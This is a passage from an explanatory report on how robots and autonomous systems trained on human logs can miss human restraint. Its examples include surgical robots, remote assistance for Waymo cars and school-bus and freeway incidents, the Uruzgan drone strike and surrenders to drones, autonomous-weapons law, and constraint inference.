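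Such a model also needs examples that experts have labelled. Adrales, Ardito and colleagues asked 11 surgeons to rate ten gallbladder videos as "safe" or "unsafe" using a six-item form based on the critical view. Shared criteria like these may produce more agreement than St-Martin found when surgeons said what worried them. Where experts still disagree, a cautious developer could have the robot stop whenever any of them would, though this would cause more needless stops.

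### Living animals and present practice

Researchers have begun testing learned policies in living animals, where mistakes cause bleeding. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded appendix removals on four rabbits. They trained a policy on 849 of these recordings and let it control two robot arms on four other rabbits. It completed the operation in three.

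The missing sense of touch matters more here than with the da Vinci. The surgeon held the instruments and could feel the tissue, while the sensors recorded only the instruments' position, angle and jaw opening. If the surgeon eased off because something resisted, the log shows only the easing off. As with the pig gallbladders, most of the recorded cuts were rehearsals, in which the surgeon pressed the pedal for the electric cutting tool with the current off. The surgeon used current only in a final recording for each animal.

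The team deliberately left the jaw opening out of the policy's inputs, which was safer than letting the policy copy its own behavior. When the policy received that input, it learned to keep closing jaws that were already closed, a form of latching.

Much of the caution in the rabbit operations came from outside the policy, so it didn't depend on whether the policy had learned when to hold back. The surgeon decided when to move from one phase to the next, because the model that was supposed to do this from video failed with the camera used in the live operations. The controller limited the tools to 50 millimetres per second, although the surgeon had sometimes moved them at 110. Current could flow only if the policy requested it twice in a row and strongly enough, the jaws were closed, the system was armed, and a person permitted it.

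In other work in living bodies, the robot has a less dangerous job. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* (2026) describes a system that controlled the camera throughout complete operations while a surgeon operated. The view was consistently better than with a human assistant, and reported workload was lower. A badly aimed camera can still hide a danger, but the surgeon can see that the view is poor and stop.

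*Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a 2026 review, places most commercial surgical robots at Level 0 (no autonomy), while Nelson and colleagues place surgical robots at Level 1 (the robot assists). At either level, a surgeon still controls the instruments and decides whether the view is good enough to place the first clip.

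## Driving: from human and remote drivers to driverless cars

Surgeons still control almost every surgical robot, but driverless cars already carry paying passengers in several American cities. Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). If such cars learn from people, what they learn depends partly on whether those people drove from inside the car or remotely.

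Someone driving from inside the car can hear sirens, feel the tyres slip and make eye contact with pedestrians. A remote driver also steers and brakes, but over a video link. A remote assistant doesn't steer or brake, but responds to a query from the car, such as whether a lane is closed, by picking an answer or suggesting a path. The log therefore records a question and a reply rather than a stretch of driving.

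### Who steers, and whose logs train the car

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies what their remote staff do. The trucking company Aurora replied that its staff can advise a driverless truck but cannot drive it (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). The table combines five companies' replies with figures from *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Markey's office. In the table, delay is the time information takes to travel one way between the car and the remote staff.

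| Company | What remote staff may do | Reported one-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Advise | None given |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve manoeuvres | 100–140 milliseconds, at worst 500 |
| Tesla | Advise, reposition the car, and drive it as a last resort | None given |
| Waymo | Advise | 150 milliseconds from the US, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | Advise | At worst 333 milliseconds |

Of these five, only Tesla lets remote staff drive in the ordinary sense. They can take control only at 2 mph or less, and the car then limits them to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February it had never used the tool outside training. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, which is far too few to be driving them.

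The replies do not show which of these people's logs are used to train the driving software. Aurora reviews recorded sessions for "product enhancements", which may or may not include training. Tesla, Waymo and Zoox also log what their remote staff do and say they use the records for audits and safety reviews. None of the four companies mentions training the software on these records. Waymo says it has never used remote drivers, so any human driving in its training data presumably came from people inside cars, who could be its own staff or other road users recorded by its sensors.

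### Caution that comes from the link

A remote driver gets less information than someone in the car. If the link carries no sound, they may miss a siren until the ambulance appears on camera. They cannot feel how hard the car is braking or that the road is slippery. The cameras may leave out things that a driver would notice at the edge of vision, and the video always arrives slightly late. Some links carry more than others. Zoox's assistants, for example, receive audio as well as video from the car.

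Delay is the easiest of these losses to quantify. Motional, another of the seven companies, reported that information takes 300 milliseconds to travel from the car to its staff and 80 milliseconds to travel back. If someone steered over such a link and reacted instantly, a car at 30 mph would still travel about five metres between an event and the car's response, and a car at 10 mph would travel 1.7 metres. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a 2019 paper by Neumeier and colleagues as saying that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The office adds that no research has established such a limit for remote assistance.

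A remote driver who knows about the connection delay will probably drive more slowly, brake earlier and leave larger gaps. This caution is sensible for a remote driver, but the policy that replaces the driver runs inside the car and doesn't have that delay. Unless the log records the delay, nothing in it distinguishes this caution from caution about the road, and a policy cloned from the log will copy both.

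Tesla's limits would make the problem extreme. Any log of its staff driving directly would begin at walking pace or below and stay at or under 10 mph on any road. A policy trained only on those logs would have no examples of faster driving. It could also learn little from the low speeds about where the driver thought it wise to slow down.

Missing cues may also make remote drivers less careful. A driver who cannot feel the car move may misjudge its speed, and one who cannot hear a horn will not slow down for it. The same log could then contain needless caution on an empty street and too little at a busy junction.

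Delay can also distort the timing of the log. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 mph when a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead. With Motional's delays, the remote driver sees this 0.3 seconds later and takes 0.7 seconds to react, and the braking command takes another 0.08 seconds to reach the car. By then the pedestrian is about 15 metres away. If the log pairs each command with the image the car recorded when that command arrived, it shows the driver starting to brake at 15 metres. A driver in the car with the same reflexes would have started at about 21 metres.

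Engineers can correct the timing by pairing each command with the image that was on the driver's screen. Storing the delay with every entry would also help with the speed, because training could then compare a driver's slow stretches on a poor connection with the same driver's behaviour on a good one.

### When the car stopped and a person sent it on

Remote assistance avoids most of these problems because the car still controls its own speed and braking. But the assistants' logs cover only situations in which the car requested help. When a car enters a closed lane without requesting help, the logs gain no example of an assistant telling it to wait.

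How companies assess assistants may also affect the assistants' answers. Waymo's letter to the senator lists correctness and handling time as its measures of performance. Scoring assistants on handling time could discourage them from checking a situation again, although Waymo also withdraws an assistant's certification immediately after a mistake.

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the arms were still out. There was no crash. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation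 Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The investigation is still open, and the reason for the wrong answer is unknown.

Here the car had stopped and a person's answer sent it on, which reverses the usual pattern of a person's restraint not being passed on to the machine. In a remote-assistance log, the episode would look like any other question with a clear reply. Unless an auditor corrected the label, a program trained on the log would learn from an example in which a bus with flashing lights and extended arms was marked "not active".

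The companies say their cars can reject bad advice. Waymo's letter describes a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it. That safeguard works when the car detects the danger itself. In Austin, the car had asked for help with the deciding fact, so it presumably had little basis for overruling the answer.

Copying the other drivers on the street would not have helped, because five other vehicles passed the stopped bus, four of them before the Waymo did.

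### Rolling stops

Some bad habits are so common that a policy could copy them and still look like a good driver. For example, at an all-way stop, where every road into the junction has a stop sign, every car must come to a complete stop, but many drivers only slow down, look and carry on.

In January 2022, Tesla recalled up to 53,822 cars whose driver-assistance software could do the same. Its filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, is NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022). A function called "rolling stop" let the car pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph if all of these conditions held:

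- The function was switched on in the settings.
- The car was approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph.
- It detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists near the junction.
- Visibility was good enough on the approach.
- Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop.

The behaviour was therefore designed, to use the filing's word, and Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality* confirms that a software update introduced it. The filing does not mention learning from drivers, though the function presumably relied on trained networks to detect pedestrians and cars. The recall helps to show what would happen if a policy picked up a habit from logs, but it is not an example of one doing so.

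If most drivers in a log roll through quiet all-way stops, a policy cloned from it will mostly do so too. These drivers have usually looked both ways first, but the log will not show this unless a camera faces the driver, so the policy could learn to roll through without checking whether anyone is coming. Tesla's engineers wrote that check into the rolling-stop function as explicit conditions, whereas a cloned policy would have to learn it from the times when someone was coming and the driver stopped.

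Like the pauses that robot engineers delete, a complete stop at an empty junction looks pointless in a log. Stopping gives a driver more time to notice someone they have missed, which matters only on the rare occasions when someone is there. Tesla knew of no crashes caused by the function, but acknowledged in its filing that entering a junction without stopping may increase the risk of one.

Failures to stop came up again a year later, after Tesla had promised to disable the function. Fortune (2023) reports that a recall of 362,758 Teslas listed failing to stop completely as an example of unsafe behaviour around junctions. These failures could have had a different cause, so the recall does not show that the cars had learned the habit from people.

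Designers can also give a car restraint that human drivers often lack. Waymo says its cars strictly obey posted speed limits. A policy that copied ordinary drivers would probably speed about as often as they do.

### Patrol cars and closed lanes

Designed behaviour can still fail when one rule favours moving and another favours waiting. Something like this happened on freeways in 2026, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In April, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones six times. On one day in May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way.

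According to the filing, the cause was a failure to recognise the construction zone, a mistaken priority on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. In June, Waymo updated the software to recognise construction zones better, rank them above other hazards and slow the car when it might be in one. The update also improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles there. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June.

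On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down.

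On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) quotes the department as calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". To return, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The company has also paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets. It says the recent incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

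In a traffic break, patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them so that the road ahead empties, perhaps to let a crew clear debris. A human driver who saw slow police cars with open road beyond them would probably infer that the officers wanted everyone to stay back, even without knowing why. The hazard may be a mile ahead, out of sight of any driver or camera, but the visible patrol cars can serve as evidence of it. In the terms of the car-horn example, the reason is hidden, but a policy could still infer it from what it observes.

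It would be hard to learn from ordinary driving logs to stay behind a patrol car during a traffic break, because drivers usually overtake a slow vehicle with open road ahead of it. Traffic breaks are so rare that a policy could overtake every time and still match the logs almost perfectly. To do better, it would have to give great weight to the patrol car's lights and markings, or to the way the car moves across the lanes.

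None of this shows why the Waymo car tried to pass. The statements ABC News quotes from the department and the company do not mention training data, and the June recall attributed the earlier incidents to recognition and priorities. A hand-written rule for getting around slow traffic could produce the same manoeuvre as a habit copied from human drivers.

Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. If a specialist brakes for a patrol car before the software does, the log will contain an example that is rare in ordinary driving. A later section explains how policies can learn from such takeovers.

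### What crash rates measure

Waymo's overall safety record is strong evidence that driverless cars are not generally reckless. The company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and compared its cars with human drivers in similar conditions. Sataua reports that Waymo's cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes that caused injuries and 95 per cent fewer that caused serious injury or worse. They also had 93 per cent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

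A separate study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million driverless miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix and 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

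Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so data from earlier miles may not apply to its current cars. The figures also combine different kinds of road. Waymo began offering freeway trips in California only in November 2025, so most of the 270 million miles were presumably on city streets, and the average is less informative about freeways.

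Even so, differences this large suggest that the cars have much of the restraint that prevents common crashes, such as slowing near pedestrians and keeping a safe distance. We can't tell from these differences whether that restraint came from human logs, designed rules, practice in simulation, or never being tired or drunk.

Crash rates are much less sensitive to restraint that seldom prevents a crash. In the autumn of 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for school buses, then drove on while the lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a feature meant to keep the cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. After a software release that August changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior, some wrongly calculated that they were blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and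 moved off.

Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions, so the fault added nothing to the crash rate. If one in every 1,000 illegal passes ended in a collision with a child, 12 passes would cause an average of 0.012 collisions, and it might take thousands of passes for the problem to show up in crash statistics. Cameras like those on the bus in the later Austin incident measure the problem far more directly, because they record each vehicle that fails to stop.

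Yielding to gestures is harder to count. If a road worker raises a hand and the car edges past, there is usually no crash or citation. Someone would have to find the moment in the video, decide what the worker meant, and judge whether the car should have waited. A car that stays still after a pedestrian waves it on has also misread a gesture, but this mistake only causes a delay.

A fair measure would also need the same count for human drivers, since five other vehicles passed the bus in Austin that morning. Before deciding on the 2025 recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often people illegally pass school buses. If people do this more often than Waymo's cars do, the cars could be safer than the average driver near buses and still lack a form of restraint that the law requires of everyone.

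Crash rates per mile also leave out decisions not to drive. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, reports that the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were active, and that Waymo refused. He notes that the company could also have put safety drivers in the cars. If Waymo had agreed to stop, its logs would have contained no driving at those hours and no sign of the precaution, just as the shelf-stocking robot's logs would not show the shop manager's decision to keep it switched off.

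## Drones: from remote crews to autonomous attack

In Austin, a car passed a school bus because one remote assistant gave a wrong answer. A strike from a large military drone involves many more people, most of whom never touch the controls. They share warnings, doubts and approvals by radio, text chat and conversation, so a log of video and flight commands can leave out the exchange that decided the outcome.

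### Who can hold back a strike

A pilot steered the Predator, an armed drone that the US Air Force used in Afghanistan, and a sensor operator aimed its camera. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) reports that analysts at bases around the world watched the same video, and that an air controller, with the troops or at a nearby command post, relayed messages between the crew and the ground commander. Commanders can also ask a military lawyer whether a strike would be legal.

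| Person | How they can hold a strike back | Where a record might remain |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Questions the order or declines to fire | Flight commands, cockpit audio |
| Sensor operator | Points out what does not fit | Camera movements, cockpit audio |
| Video analyst | Reports children, or an absence of weapons | Text chat |
| Air controller | Passes on doubts as well as threats | Radio |
| Ground commander | Withholds approval | Radio |
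| Military lawyer | Advises against the strike | Command-post notes, if anyone took them |

A teleoperation log normally holds only the video, the flight commands and the camera movements. Other records of a strike decision may survive, but often in separate places. The Los Angeles Times' *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan* describes a strike in Helmand province that involved marines in Afghanistan, a drone crew in Nevada, an analyst in Indiana and an intelligence coordinator in California. An investigator would need records from all four to learn why the strike went ahead.

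### The Uruzgan strike

On 21 February 2010, three vehicles were carrying about 30 civilians through the mountains of central Afghanistan. According to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, the passengers included men hoping to find work in Iran, students returning to university, shopkeepers going to buy stock, and people on their way to medical appointments. US special forces and Afghan troops were operating in the village of Khod, in Uruzgan province, and the Americans suspected the vehicles were bringing insurgents to attack them.

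The US military watched the convoy for more than four hours. The Los Angeles Times obtained the official record of the radio and cockpit conversations and published it as *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (2011). The record covers a Predator crew in Nevada, video analysts in Florida known as screeners, the crew of an AC-130 aircraft overhead and the special operations unit on the ground.

The Predator's sensor operator zoomed in on the people in the back of a pickup and said they all had a cold spot on their chest in the infrared image. The pilot answered that people there had started wrapping things in their clothes so that crews could not identify the items. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* points out that the crew treated the failure to see weapons as a sign of hidden weapons. By that reasoning, a picture of unarmed passengers could not have cleared them.

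When the screeners reported children, the pilot and the sensor operator both doubted the report. The Week's *Anatomy of a tragic error* quotes the pilot asking, "Why didn't he say 'possible' child?" and complaining that the screeners were quick to report children but not a rifle. A few minutes later, the pilot, whose job included passing on the screeners' observations, weakened their warning by telling the ground unit about "a possible rifle and two possible children near the SUV".

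The crew also relied on intercepted phone calls, which no camera could have picked up. Intelligence staff had been listening for several hours to calls that suggested a Taliban unit was assembling nearby. According to The Week, the crew took the calls as confirmation that the convoy held insurgents.

The ground commander, an army captain, called in the strike, and helicopters carried it out. CTV News reports that after their first salvo, the helicopter crews saw brightly coloured clothing, a strong clue that women were present, and stopped firing. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reports up to 23 killed and 12 injured. The Los Angeles Times later reported at least 15 dead.

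Major General Timothy McHale led the investigation. The Spokesman-Review's *Probe rips drone crew in deaths* quotes its finding that the Predator crew "ignored or downplayed" information suggesting the convoy was not an attacking force, and that their reporting was "inaccurate and unprofessional". By this account, the crew led the ground commander to believe that the vehicles held only armed insurgents. The later Los Angeles Times article places more responsibility on the commander, reporting that both he and the pilot disregarded the screeners' warnings.

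Ground units and commanders shared the fault with the crew. The US Air Force (2010) said the investigation described problems with communication, experience and decision-making among ground and air units, including command posts in Afghanistan. McHale also criticised commanders for taking nearly 12 hours to report ample evidence of civilian casualties. According to Stars and Stripes, the special operations headquarters at first refused to report that civilians had probably died, although the Predator's video showed women and children at the scene.

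### What the Predator's log would teach

The Predator did not fire, but its crew's messages helped to cause the attack. A developer who sorted the drone's flights by whether it had released a weapon would file this one under "no strike", beside flights in which a crew had recognised civilians and held back. The flight commands would show only that the crew watched patiently for four hours.

Better cameras would have helped only partly. A US spokesman, Rear Admiral Gregory Smith, told reporters that the crew could see only a handful of people in the back of a pickup, because the others were inside closed cars. Smith thought the crew should have reported that those cars might hold civilians. "They did not report the ambiguity of what they were seeing," he said, according to CTV News. To show restraint, the crew would have had to recognise how little they could establish from the video.

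Adding the transcript to the training data would supply the screeners' warnings, but a cloned policy would learn to respond to them as the crew did. In the recording, someone reports children, the pilot softens the report, and the operation continues. To learn to heed the warnings, the policy would need a label marking the crew's response as a mistake. A general's investigation provided that label months later, but few flights get such a label.

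The helicopters' recordings would be more useful. Bright clothing is visible in them, and the crews stopped firing soon after seeing it, so a policy could in principle learn the connection from the log alone. But the crews stopped only after the first salvo, so a policy that copied them exactly would also fire before looking closely enough.

Even a program that always followed the law might not protect people well enough. Holder (2022) uses the Uruzgan strike to challenge the assumption that civilian harm is acceptable whenever the attack was legal. If a developer trained a program only on strikes that lawyers had approved, the data could still include attacks in which people had reported ambiguous evidence as clear.

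### Surrendering to a drone

In Ukraine, drone operators have often held fire for a reason that their cameras could see. On 17 June 2025, a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Pain was flying an explosive drone towards a Russian soldier when the soldier raised his hands. The pilot broke off and used the drone to escort the man to Ukrainian positions, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian troops capture Russian soldier using FPV drone* (2025). (FPV stands for "first-person view", because the pilot sees through the drone's camera.)

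Militarnyi's *Russian Soldier Surrenders to FPV Drone Operated by Ukraine's 31st Brigade* describes a crew under orders to attack two soldiers, one in a building and one in a basement. A neighbouring unit killed the first. A drone strike injured the second, but on another flight the operators saw him signal with his hands that he wanted to surrender, and they took him prisoner.

In an earlier case, a colonel rather than the pilot made the decision. DroneXL (2023), drawing on the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that a Russian soldier named Anitin pleaded with a drone above his trench. A control centre received the pictures, and Colonel Pavlo Fedosenko ordered, "Try to take him alive."

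Sparing a soldier who surrenders is a legal duty. Russia and Ukraine are both parties to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions. The Lieber Institute's *The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones* explains that Article 41 forbids attacks on a person who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", and that lawyers widely regard this rule as binding on all states. The protection lasts as long as the person commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. It also covers people whose wounds leave them unable to defend themselves. DCAF's *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law* notes that Article 40 prohibits orders that there be no survivors.

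Footage of the 2025 case would show both the raised hands and the drone's change of course. A policy could learn from this if enough such flights occurred and stayed in the training data. Footage of Anitin would be harder to learn from because it would show him pleading and, some time later, the operators trying to save him, but not the colonel's order. If the colonel had ordered the crew to continue, the video up to that moment would have looked the same.

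Footage would not show whether an operator held fire to obey the law, to gain a prisoner for questioning or exchange, or because friendly infantry were close enough to collect the man. The reason would matter on later flights, because Article 41 protects a soldier who surrenders far from any infantry, while an operator who spared people only when it was convenient might attack him. If most surrenders in a log happened near Ukrainian positions, a policy could learn to rely on location as well as, or instead of, the gesture.

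An operator may also have expected the surrender. Ukraine runs a programme for surrendering to drones and a hotline for Russian soldiers, which had received over 17,000 inquiries by June 2023, according to DroneXL. If a soldier had agreed by phone to walk to a meeting point, the operator would know why he was in the open. The call is unobserved context here, so a policy would detect only a soldier approaching.

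Nobody outside the armed forces can tell how typical such restraint is. Khomenko, in *Ukrainian Drone Units Forced Over 100 Russian Soldiers to Surrender This Winter*, reports a count of surrenders to drone units in the winter of 2026 by Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov. The figure comes from one side in the war, and units have good reason to publish the surrenders they accepted but not the ones they ignored.

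Other operators' logs would record abuses instead of restraint. Human Rights Watch (2024) documented Russian forces killing Ukrainian soldiers who were trying to surrender, and in at least one case found evidence of explicit orders to kill them. A separate Human Rights Watch investigation in the city of Kherson found that Russian drone operators frequently attacked individual civilians.

### What Ukraine's footage is used to train

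Ukraine has what may be the world's largest collection of combat drone footage. In January 2026, it opened the Brave1 Dataroom, a secure platform where developers train and test military AI on battlefield data, CEPA reports. The US software company Palantir helped develop it, according to Resilience Media. By June, over 100 Ukrainian companies had access, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence.

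In March, Fedorov announced that allies could use the data to train drone software, according to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026). DW describes a portal that gives allied governments and defence companies more than two million hours of footage, with over five terabytes added every day. UNITED24 Media reports that partners can train models on the platform without direct access to classified information. Enabled Intelligence, a private company in Virginia, also offers half a million hours of Ukrainian footage, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine gives allies thousands of hours of battlefield footage* (2026).

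The ministry gives a defensive example of how the data is used. Companies use ordinary and thermal images of aircraft and drones to develop interceptors that automatically detect and attack enemy drones, which have no one on board who could surrender.

UNITED24 Media describes videos of drone attacks on soldiers and vehicles, including a soldier jumping and a driver swerving to avoid a drone, and expects the videos to support automated targeting. According to Resilience Media, Fedorov has said that the same datasets already train the networks that detect ground and air targets in DELTA, Ukraine's battlefield management system.

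Automatic detection is in use, and Reuters reports that militaries around the world are starting to use systems that can guide a drone to its target without a pilot. It is harder to establish from public reports whether any Ukrainian system chooses which person to attack without human approval.

Most of this training differs from behavioural cloning. People mark objects in video frames, and a detector learns to find similar objects. It doesn't learn when pilots attacked and when they turned away. If a soldier raises his hands, a detector that labels him a soldier is still correct, so restraint depends on what happens after the detection. A person who reviews the detection can notice the raised hands. If another program acts on it instead, someone must have given that program a way to recognise surrender.

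Ukraine does not appear to have disclosed whether the platform keeps flights that ended without a strike, or how it labels them. An archive of two million hours must include many hours in which nobody fired, if only because drones spend so much time searching and watching. But even if the platform keeps these flights, a label of "no strike" would not show whether a soldier surrendered, the pilot saw a child, the radio link failed or the battery ran low. Success-only filtering would discard all of these flights, whatever the reason.

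Annotation is also selective. UNITED24 Media mentions "millions" of annotated frames from "tens of thousands" of flights. If these frames belong to the archive that DW describes, and the video runs at 25 frames per second, ten million annotated frames would be about one in 18,000. Whether a model learns to recognise surrender therefore depends more on whether anyone has marked surrenders in the archive than on the archive's size.

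### How much judgment must stay with people

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, wants a treaty that would ban the use of autonomous weapons against people. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention after a person activates it. That person doesn't choose the specific target and probably won't know exactly when or where the weapon will strike. Many such weapons already exist, but militaries typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, often with a supervisor who can cancel an attack.

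The ICRC's legal argument has three steps:

1. The law requires people to judge whether each attack is lawful, and they cannot delegate this to a machine.
2. With an autonomous weapon, the last chance to judge is when someone activates it. They must therefore be sure that every strike it could make would be lawful, for as long as it is active and wherever it can reach.
3. This is feasible only if the lawfulness of attacking a target is unlikely to change in the meantime. A warship remains a military target, but a soldier can become protected within seconds by surrendering or being wounded.

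Pain's flight illustrates the third step. The target may well have been lawful when the drone took off, but he became protected while it was on its way, and the pilot could still respond.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) therefore proposes a ban on any autonomous weapon that is triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. Autonomous attacks on objects would remain legal only if the objects were military by nature. A bus that had carried troops would be excluded, because it might be back in civilian use by the time a weapon struck it.

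The ICRC also wants to prohibit weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It compares using them to firing blind. A cloned policy could fall under the proposed ban if its developers couldn't tell whether it had learned to respond to raised hands or to something else that appeared with them, as in the brake-light example.

The ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons excludes those that only navigate by themselves or "lock on" to a target that a person has already chosen. A drone that flew the last part of its course alone towards a soldier whom a pilot had selected would not count as autonomous. If the pilot could no longer call it off, the soldier's surrender would not stop the attack. Other rules, including Article 41, would still apply to the people who launched the drone.

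The United States takes a more permissive approach. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, whose current version dates from 25 January 2023, requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires rigorous testing of hardware and software, and the department's summary says that a weapon must have proved reliable under realistic conditions. People who authorise or operate these weapons must follow the law of war.

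An official told Breaking Defense that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". The word "appropriate" allows different amounts of human control over different weapons. An operator might approve each target, supervise a weapon that attacks by itself, or activate one and leave it unsupervised. These options roughly match the Pentagon's three levels of autonomy, which Just Security lists as semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous.

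Supporters can reasonably argue that no single fixed rule would suit both a ship's defence against missiles, where a person may be too slow, and a strike on a village, where there may be hours to decide. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepts that the wording recognises the value of human judgment, but criticises the 2023 revision for leaving the directive's ambiguities in place. People exercised judgment at every stage of the Uruzgan strike and it still killed civilians, so the number of people involved is weak evidence of how good their judgment was.

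The directive excludes munitions that an operator guides manually, so it probably does not cover a hand-flown explosive drone, but it would cover an autonomous drone trained on recordings of such flights. Testing would then have to reveal any restraint that the pilots had shown but the drone had not learned.

On 21 November 2026, a conference of the 128 parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended without a mandate to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons (JURIST, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). The convention works by consensus, and major military powers, including the United States and Russia, opposed the mandate. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing law already covers these weapons. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported binding rules or were open to negotiating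 them.

The conference instead gave a group of experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and put off deciding whether it would be binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is preparing an Autonomous Warfare Command. Two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed the command, an internal memo set near-term deadlines to firm it up (Vincent, 2026).

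### Whether a machine could show more restraint

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has argued that autonomous weapons could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can wait when a target is uncertain, even at the risk of being destroyed. It also feels no fear or anger. Arkin adds that people tend to fit new information into what they already believe and neglect whatever contradicts it.

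The Uruzgan strike supports that last point. The Predator crew expected insurgents, so they doubted the report of children and, when they saw no weapons, assumed the weapons were hidden. Fear for their own safety cannot explain this, since they were in Nevada. They may have feared for the troops in Khod, but a robot built to protect those troops would be under the same pressure to act early, from whatever penalty its designers set for acting too late.

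The argument is weaker for a policy trained on logs. A program that copies an angry operator will attack where that operator attacked, though it feels no anger. If operators tended to see threats in ambiguous scenes, a program trained on their logs will too. Arkin's own design avoids this with a separate component that checks each proposed attack against written constraints drawn from the laws of war and blocks any attack that violates them.

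Such a component still needs the relevant facts to apply its constraints. A rule against attacking people who surrender would have spared the soldier who raised his hands only if the software had recognised the gesture. In Uruzgan, to apply a rule against attacking vehicles that might contain children, the system would have had to receive the screeners' report and give it more weight than the pilot did. Arkin has accepted that machines should not have this role until they can meet the standard, and has supported a moratorium in the meantime.

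## Inferring prohibitions from what operators never did, or writing them down

Arkin's safeguard relies on constraints that people write in advance. A developer who has only a log might try to work out the constraints from it, which researchers call constraint inference. For example, if operators keep passing up the quickest route, perhaps they weren't allowed to use it.

### A detour as evidence

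Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the idea into a calculation. They assume that operators usually choose paths with a high reward but sometimes choose worse ones. The probability of a path ξ is

P(ξ) = e^R(ξ) / Z if the path is allowed, and 0 if it is forbidden

Here R(ξ) is the path's total reward, and Z is the sum of e^R over the allowed paths, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Forbidding a path removes its term from Z, so every remaining path becomes more probable.

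Suppose a robot can reach a storeroom through a short corridor, for a reward of −2, or by a longer route, for a reward of −4. An unrestricted operator takes the corridor with probability e⁻² / (e⁻² + e⁻⁴), or 88 per cent. The log contains ten trips, all by the longer route. The chance of this is about 6 in 10 billion if the corridor is allowed, and 1 if it is forbidden, since the longer route is then the only one. Even a developer who had put the probability of a prohibition at one in a million should now be almost sure there is one.

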